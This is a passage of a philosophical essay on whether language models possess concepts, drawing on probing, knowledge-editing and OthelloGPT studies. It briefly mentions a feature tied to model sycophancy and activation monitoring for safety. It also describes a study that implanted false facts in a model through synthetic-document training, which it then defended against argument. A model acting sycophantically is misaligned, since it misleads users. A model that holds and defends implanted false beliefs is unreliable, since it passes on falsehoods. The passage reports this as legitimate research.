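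### Rival patterns

Two descriptions can also fit the same data about equally well. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown both bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the simple bars of frame E and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated but is wrong only 5% of the time. For 900 dots, recording the exceptions to Brown's rule takes at least 258 bits and recording the exceptions to Jones's takes 823, so Brown has the shorter description overall if his rule is no more than 565 bits longer than Jones's. Jones may still win more money, because his rule is quicker to apply, which lets him place more bets. Dennett considers both patterns real.

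Dennett thinks the same can happen when people interpret each other. Jones and Brown might attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict most of what she does, and each treats his failures as noise. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, with no pattern that either could use to improve his predictions. Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the difference, because Jones and Brown may disagree about what Ella will do next, while switching temperature scales never changes a prediction. Even so, he holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

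Suppose a tester asks a language model whether each of 1,000 passages is in French, and 40 of the passages are in Occitan. The model outputs "yes" for all the French passages, 20 of the Occitan ones and no others. Jones says that it has the concept *French* and made 20 mistakes by accepting Occitan passages. Brown says that it has a broader concept, *French or Occitan*, and made 20 mistakes by rejecting Occitan passages. Their descriptions are about equally long and have the same number of exceptions. Dennett describes a similar case in which two people agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. He says that there is no answer to the question of which program it is really running.

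If that is right, the model is correct or mistaken about a particular Occitan passage only relative to one of the two interpretations. Critics could reject the deflationary account on this ground, since a concept is supposed to determine which applications are wrong. Defenders can reply that people are sometimes in the same position. Someone who calls Occitan a kind of French may be misinformed about Occitan or may use "French" more broadly, and what they have said and done so far may not settle which.

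Often, though, more evidence would break the tie. The tester could ask the model whether Occitan is a separate language, or tell it that a passage is Occitan and see whether it withdraws its answer. Researchers could look for a state that separates the 20 accepted passages from the 20 rejected ones, and check whether changing that state changes the answer. Dennett's view allows for this, because more data can make one description better than the other. He only denies that a tie must always break. Fodor would say that the right structure inside the system settles the matter even when its behaviour does not. Researchers can look for such a structure directly in language models, which they could not do in brains in 1991.

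## What possessing a concept requires beyond representing a property

A thermostat has an internal state that rises and falls with the temperature and controls the heating. The state can be wrong, for example when sunlight falls on the sensor. It arguably represents the temperature, but few people would say that the thermostat has the concept of temperature. Similarly, a direction that met all of Harding's criteria could represent French without the network having the concept of French. Philosophers disagree about what the thermostat lacks, and therefore about what else a network would need.

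### What the thermostat lacks

Jerry Fodor's account requires the least knowledge. In *Concepts* (1998), he held that to have a concept is to have a mental symbol with a lawlike connection to a property. Someone has the concept *doorknob* if a symbol in their mind has this connection to being a doorknob, whatever else they believe about doors. The view is called atomism because having a concept doesn't require making any particular inference or having any other concept. To allow for mistakes, Fodor added that a mistaken connection depends on the correct one, but not the reverse. For example, if French names in English text also activate the symbol for French, this is an error if the names would not activate it unless French text did, while French text would activate it even if the names did not.

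A decodable direction is evidence that a state is connected to French text, but it doesn't show which connections depend on which, or that the state is a symbol. For Fodor, a symbol is something that mental processes can combine with other symbols to form thoughts, such as *the letter is French*. The thermostat's state has a lawlike connection to temperature, but it isn't a symbol in this sense because it never combines with anything.

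Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), gave inference a much larger role. On his view, each concept has a possession condition, which specifies what a thinker must be disposed to do in order to have it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find three inferences compelling without needing a further reason for them: from the two premises A and B to "A and B", from "A and B" to A, and from "A and B" to B.

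Possession conditions concern transitions between states, but a probe examines one state at a time. A network could use the French direction to infer from "this text is French" that "someone who reads only Korean won't understand it". Two networks could share that direction in an early layer even if only one of them ever makes the inference. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that text contains rich evidence of how concepts relate to each other, so language models can learn these relations from text alone. One objection is that if every relation helps to define a concept, any change of belief changes every concept. Peacocke avoids this by including only a few inferences in each concept's possession condition, but there is no agreed list for *French*. Another objection is that a model might reproduce the statistical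 traces of an inference without making it.

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), requires that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the letter is French and that the soup is cold can also think that the letter is cold. A thermostat's state may mean that it is 18 degrees here and now, but the thermostat cannot think that it was 18 degrees yesterday, or that the soup is 18 degrees.

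A direction that marks French in texts about both cooking and football may be the part shared by thoughts that something is French. It leaves out what each thought is about. A probe's score for a passage does not distinguish "this passage is French" from "the letter that this passage mentions is French". To satisfy the constraint, a network needs a way to attach French to one item and English to another. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models attach attributes to entities by adding matching "binding" vectors to the activations for both.

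Other philosophers identify having a concept with having certain abilities. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, emphasises the abilities to decide whether the concept applies to a case and to perform tasks that require it. Both come in degrees, so a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, also includes inferential relations, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. He discusses an image-recognition network that learned to detect aeroplanes while training to recognise hangars and airfields, which suggests that it had learned something about how these things are related. But he adds that the network may instead have detected shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and that any set of example images leaves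 room for such alternatives.

On an ability view, a decodable direction supplies information that a network could use for sorting. But even a network that uses the direction may still lack the concept. Freiesleben mentions Florian Boge's term "functional concept proxies" for states that play a concept's inferential role in some contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

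### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two aims of interpretability research. The first, conceptual interpretability, is to find out which concepts a system is using, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. The second, propositional interpretability, is to find out which propositions it represents and what attitude it takes to them, such as belief or desire. The difference matters for safety. If a monitor detects *kill* and *humans* in a model's activations, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is clear, the model might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

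Ordinary probing detects only concepts, but some probes can detect propositions. The probes for OthelloGPT, for example, can decode whether there is a black disc on a particular square. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe for names and another for countries, then used a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, these probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This is close to what Evans's constraint requires, because the method can pair any of the names with any of the countries. Chalmers points out that such methods apply to states that resemble beliefs, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

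He is also willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this broad sense, a system can have states that are true or false without having any concepts to build them from.

Some features that look like concepts may not be. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature might instead reflect a behavioural tendency. Similarly, a direction that separates French text from other text could reflect that the model is preparing to write French rather than judging what it is reading.

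### Turning the accounts into tests

The accounts suggest testing whether a model sorts new cases, draws inferences, recombines what it has learned, and changes related judgements when researchers change its internal state. Researchers often test the first three through behaviour alone, but changing the internal state connects the results to a particular direction in that state.

Suppose researchers give a model a French dessert recipe and move its activations along the probe's direction until it outputs that the recipe is in English. They could then ask it other questions.

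| Question | Normal answer | Answer if the same state supports all these judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What language is the recipe in? | French | English |
| Could someone who reads only English follow it? | No | Yes |
| A parrot repeats the recipe word for word. What language does it seem to speak? | French | English |
| Is the recipe for a dessert? | Yes | Yes |

If only the first answer changed, the direction would control little besides the label. If the last answer also changed, the intervention would probably have done general damage. When Sakata and colleagues edited a place's country, its continent often changed too, so at least some directions affect more than one judgement.

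People can also use the concept *French* when no French text is in front of them, for instance to answer a question in English about which language people speak in Lyon. Kim and Lee trained their probes on French sentences, so their results do not show whether the same direction affects the network's answer to such a question. The thermostat has no comparable ability, because it cannot consider a temperature that it isn't measuring.

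To test recombination, researchers often train models on artificial languages, which lets them control which combinations the models have seen. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Researchers later attributed many of these failures to quirks in how the benchmark represented meanings, and removing those quirks improved performance significantly. Evans's constraint mainly requires putting known elements into familiar structures, so on his account these failures are at most weak evidence that the models lack concepts.

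### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. Its premise is that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake.

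"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

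Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average error rate was about 27.5% for classification and 40% for each of the other tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled in a poem with words that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

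Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for classification, to 0.55, because guessing would be right half the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling and halves the figures for all three tasks, although the study doubled only the classification figure. The post's other criticisms are better. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the study did not measure how often people make the same errors. Some of the models' errors may also be reasonable disagreements, since the examples of psychological biases came from 40 Reddit posts that experts had labelled.

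In another test, the models produced an example of a concept and then had to classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o's two answers were inconsistent 32% of the time. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, but it still made errors in 39% of the generation tasks. Its mistakes may therefore have come from a stable misunderstanding, whereas GPT-4o often had no stable interpretation.

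These models are now old. The closest thing to a retest on newer ones is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others, mostly at low reasoning effort. It uses unfamiliar rules instead of familiar concepts. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* adds five tasks: writing a program for the rule, judging whether further pairs follow it, inventing a pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

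On 400 public puzzles, the models solved between 63% and 89% in the usual format, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. Part of the drop occurs because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, and gave it either the five different tasks once each or a single task five times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with different tasks and in 20.2% with a repeated task. The difference is statistically significant but small, so much of the model's unreliability would appear even without changing the task. In two runs on the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed everything on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

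Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's program only 21% of the time, and they regard this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. However, a wrong answer will almost always conflict with a correct program, whatever caused the mistake. The model also did each task in a new conversation, where it could not see its program. The result confirms that models can state a rule and then fail to follow it, but the 21% does not measure how often this happens.

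### Decodable answers that a model does not give

Potemkin studies compare a model's answers with each other, while *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compares a model's answers with its activations. The study used 80 questions about cause and effect in which the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe trained only on questions that agree with common sense recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own "yes" or "no" answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

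The models could give the right answer when the question had a different form, so their errors do not show a general inability to express it. Qwen2.5-7B was right 98.8% of the time when asked to choose which of two things causes the other, compared with 26.3% when asked an ordinary yes-or-no question. On an ability view of concepts, the model can judge the direction of causes, but only in some formats.

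The probe's evidence is also weaker than its accuracy suggests. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, so they rely on stricter controls, with 24 questions of each of six kinds. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe classified all of these correctly, but the model also answered them all correctly. These controls therefore support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between its accuracy and the model's. When Ding and Zhang left two closely matched kinds of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, although the model still answered every question correctly, so a probe can miss an answer that the model gives.

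Ding and Zhang's interventions on Qwen2.5-7B had mixed results. Removing the decoded direction almost eliminated the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its causal reverse, while removing a random direction had hardly any effect. But changing only the value along the decoded direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying the whole state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but they did this at layer 27 of the 28-layer model, where copying the state largely amounts to copying the other question's answer.

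### Whether edited facts spread

If a model's beliefs are connected through shared concepts, changing one should change the others that follow from it and leave the rest alone. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the test with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the label's founder. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

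*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters. Averaged over five editing methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but so did 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Chalmers mentions another weakness. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome will tell people who want to see it to fly to Rome, but it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

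These failures may come more from the editing methods than from the models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested the model on tasks where the fact mattered but was not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Targeted edits to the weights rarely changed how the model did these tasks. Training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the fact, mixed with ordinary web text, often did. A model trained this way usually kept to the false fact even when another model argued against it.

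The same model can therefore apply a new fact to its distant consequences if it learns the fact in the right way. Some of this may be recall, because the synthetic documents drew on a detailed description of a world where the fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, a model used this rule to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

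### Absence or partial possession

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests designed for people cannot establish that language models understand a concept, because models can pass them and still misunderstand the concept in ways that people would not. A stronger conclusion is that such models lack the concept. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument the robustness strategy. A system with an ability should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is sufficient, so failure at one type should make us less confident that a system has the ability.

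Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's failures are evidence that it lacks a concept, but argue that failures can have other explanations. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired person may make a grammatical mistake without having lost the rule. Language models often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but their input consists of tokens, not letters, so the error is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People make systematic errors too. In some experiments, they judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, but we don't conclude that they lack the concept *and*.

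In Tyler Burge's well-known example of partial understanding, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. Burge argued that the patient still has the concept *arthritis*, because he has a false belief about arthritis and will accept correction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally against treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing. If they were, any significant difference between people and models on a task would prove that the models lack the ability.

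The comparison with people can be taken too far, because we could excuse any failure as "partial possession" of a concept. That description is informative when it predicts which cases will go wrong, as with the child who cannot yet add negative numbers. DeepSeek-R1's consistent errors might fit it. GPT-4o's frequently inconsistent answers are harder to describe as partial understanding, since there may be no single interpretation behind them that partly matches ours. GPT-5.4's failures look more like lapses, because it often passed a puzzle in one run and failed it in the other.

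Whether a model's errors show that it lacks a concept also depends on the account of concepts. On Fodor's view, a model that misapplies *slant rhyme* may still have the concept, as long as some symbol in it has the right connection to slant rhymes. On Peacocke's view, an error counts against having the concept only if it involves the inferences that define the concept. On ability views, every systematic failure counts, but most show only that the model has the concept to a lesser degree, not that it lacks it.

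Experiments on internal states could help decide between these interpretations. If altering one direction changed how a model defined slant rhyme, classified examples and produced its own, all in the same way, its ordinary mistakes would look like lapses in applying a single concept. If each task depended on a different state, the model would more likely have several narrow abilities that usually give consistent results, which is closer to Boge's concept proxies.

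## One claim judged from start to finish

This section judges the claim that OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, has the concept of a square's state, meaning whether the square is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it. This is a good test case because nobody disputes what is on an Othello board, whereas people can disagree about, for example, whether a text in Occitan counts as French.

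Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the obvious way to work out the board from a list of moves is to replay the game.

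Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and 512 activations per position. Each game is a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar games.

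### From "black or white" to "mine or yours"

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

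That conclusion depended on their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for colours.

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if "yours", and t be 1 on black's turn and 0 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m = t. No weighted sum of m and t can detect this, for the same reason that no linear probe can detect whether two activations differ. So if a network encodes m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can't detect "black", but a probe with a small hidden layer can. The scores fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square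 and guessed the colour of each disc would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

The network therefore encoded "mine" and "yours" simply, rather than the concept the researchers tried first. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" suit the task better, because a single rule for legal moves can then cover both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network arrives at these categories.

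A linear decoder can get some squares right from the moves alone, since a disc often still belongs to whoever placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* estimated the accuracy of a decoder given the record of who played where, but not the changes of colour. For black and white, the decoder's estimated accuracy was 76.2% and the probe on the activations reached 74.5%, so the network had made colour no easier to decode. For "mine" and "yours", the decoder's estimated accuracy was 80.3% and the probe reached 98.6%, which is good evidence that the network works out most of the changes of colour.

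Other networks have given similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5.

### Changing the decoded board

A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and compute the board from them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises this possibility to explain why interventions are necessary. The concern is serious for probes with hidden layers but less serious for linear probes, which have no intermediate steps for computing the board from the moves.

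Li and colleagues chose one disc in each of 1,000 positions and adjusted the activations until their probe classified that disc as the opposite colour. They then took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the board with that disc flipped, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain as recall of training games.

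Linear directions worked equally well. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The baseline in both cases was the unedited network, but general damage from the edits would be very unlikely to produce exactly the right new set of moves.

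*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the linear board state "causally determines the model's outputs". That is slightly too strong. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc after an edit, and the change lasted only because they repeated the edit at later layers. The network evidently has other information from which it can recompute a square. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board in late positions reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses the board as well as a simpler method.

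### Many local rules

The network computes the board less systematically than its probe scores suggest. It cannot replay the game move by move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Researchers who examined individual neurons found many rules that each apply only to a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

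*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe when rule-based neurons become active. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the neurons that detect trapped lines of discs are mostly in layers 5 and 6. A "bag of heuristics" of this kind is compatible with a coherent world model, although Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) contrast the two in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Some of the rules update the board state, and others use it to find legal moves. An internal state can represent a square even if a hundred unreliable rules produce it.

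Cao and colleagues found that the network still gives some probability to illegal moves, and that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the much lower figure of 0.01% because that figure counts only the network's top prediction.

### Whether the board guides new learning

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small set of games with these labels, and repeated this with other random labellings. If a network organises games by their boards, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should receive the same output, and lists that lead to different boards should often receive different outputs. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703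 and a previously untrained one scored 0.708. On the second, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.624 and the other scored 0.843, so training on Othello had made this score worse.

The trained networks tended to give the same output for different boards that allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

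This is strong evidence against the idea that training on Othello gives a network a general understanding of the game, but weaker evidence about whether it represents individual squares. The random-label test gives unrelated labels to boards that differ by one disc, so even a network with a perfect direction for every square might generalise badly. The networks' top move was also legal only about 90% of the time, so they may have learned less about the board than Li and colleagues' network had.

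The training games matter too. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vafa and others in which a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, so the claim about square states is best restricted to that version.

### Shared boards and separable parts

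Two studies from 2026 strengthen the case that the decoded state is about the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions fitted to ordinary Othello changed the network's board state in this variant nearly as well as directions fitted to the variant itself. The same directions therefore work under two different rules about which moves are legal.

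In another test, Chawla and colleagues gave the second game the same rules but scrambled its tokens, so each token stood for a different square. The directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised this to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave 0.68. The network had evidently learned the same arrangement of squares from both vocabularies.

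Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, examined how the 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, relate to each other. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). It converts the activations into a matrix B and computes

score for a square and a state = rᵀBf

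This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a general-purpose method gave only 85% accuracy. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, far more than in two control experiments. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the network itself uses these separate parts.

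### The five claims

**Presence.** The moves determine the board, so the activations almost certainly contain enough information to identify it, even in an untrained network. This would be false only if two games with different boards produced identical activations.

**Linear decodability** is established for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and false for "black" and "white". The probes work on new games and do far better than the moves alone allow, although their accuracy falls late in the game. The verdict would no longer hold if their accuracy dropped to the moves-only level on a different selection of legal games.

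The evidence that the network uses its representation of the board is strong, because editing that representation makes the network predict the right moves for the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. The main doubt is whether the edits activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary games. This is unlikely, because some neurons respond to board patterns in ordinary games. The verdict would change if removing the board state from the network's activations during ordinary games, at every layer where the network could rebuild it, left its predictions intact.

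**Content.** The state for C4 is probably about C4 rather than about which moves are legal. Li and colleagues found that the squares affecting the network's top move were almost exactly the ones that made it legal. One square can contribute to several moves, and in Chawla and colleagues' networks its state is used for more than one set of rules. Evidence from natural mistakes is missing. Researchers could find ordinary positions where the network predicts an illegal move and the probe decodes a wrong disc, then correct the network's state for that disc. If the illegal prediction usually persisted, the case for content would be much weaker. Even a good result would only show that the state is about positions in a game, since the training data contain no physical boards or discs.

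The evidence does not establish that the network has the concept, on any account that requires varied abilities. The network can only predict moves, so it cannot report who is winning or work out what would follow if C4 were empty. Vafa and colleagues' results also suggest that similar networks make little use of the board in new tasks. The verdict would change if a network learned to count discs or name the winner from a few examples, and if editing one square changed all these answers consistently.

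### Three theorists and the same facts

A consumer theorist in Millikan's tradition would look at the neurons that detect trapped lines of discs. During training, their responses improved the network's predictions when the squares really were as decoded. On this view, the internal states these neurons respond to therefore represent "mine", "yours" and "empty", even if the rules producing those states are messy. The network does not represent "black" just because a non-linear probe can recover it; some component would have to use the combination of owner and turn.

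This theorist also has to explain why the network keeps track of squares that do not affect the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, which adjusts the activations at each position to improve only the next prediction, not later ones. The myopic network represented the board much less well, so some consumers of a square's state may be at later positions in the game. But the myopic network also predicted moves less well, so its poorer representation of the board may be a side effect of unstable training.

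For a real-patterns theorist, the board is a real pattern in the activations whether or not anything in the network uses it, because the compact probe is a short program that turns activations into boards. It is harder to decide whether the network's behaviour justifies attributing the concept. In ordinary games, "it predicts legal moves" works as well as "it predicts the moves that are legal on the board it represents", and is simpler. After an edit, only the longer description works, because the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. A theorist therefore has a reason to attribute board states only if the data include interventions.

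*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story to make the attribution seem natural. Someone playing Othello hears an unseen listener call out moves that are nearly always legal, then finds a grid with two kinds of seed that matches the board. The listener must have been keeping track of the game. The story fits OthelloGPT only if the two kinds of seed swap places after every move, because the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", and these labels switch when the turn changes.

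A defender of Evans's generality constraint would mainly ask whether squares and states can recombine. The network's predictions adjust correctly when researchers put discs in impossible arrangements, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's probe can pair any square with any state. This resembles what Evans requires, but every combination has the same form and concerns the current position. There is no comparable evidence that the network can represent that C4 was mine three moves ago, or that C4 and D5 have the same owner. The defender would conclude that the network has states with some of the structure of thoughts but lacks the concept. The consumer theorist can agree, because their claim is only about content.

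### A checklist for similar claims

1. Write the claim out in full. Name the network, its training data, the layer, the position and the exact property, and say which of the five claims is at stake.
2. Define the property in at least one other way. If a linear probe fails, try definitions that are relative to the speaker, the turn or the task.
3. Test the probe on new examples and on examples of a different kind. Check that there are many more training examples than activations.
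4. Compare its score with what a similar probe achieves on the raw input, on an untrained network and on control labels.
5. Before intervening, write down exactly how the output should change. Include random directions of the same size, and check that the edited activations stay within their normal range.
6. If removing the state has no effect, look for other copies and for later layers that rebuild it.
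7. If an edit works, find the later components that respond to it and check that they also respond on ordinary input.
8. List rival contents for the state, and test the network on cases where they differ.
9. Collect the network's natural mistakes. See whether the state was wrong and whether correcting it corrects the output.
10. Test the same state in other tasks, including inferences, new combinations and questions about things that are not in the input.
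11. Name the theory of content or concepts behind the conclusion, and describe a result that would make you withdraw it.
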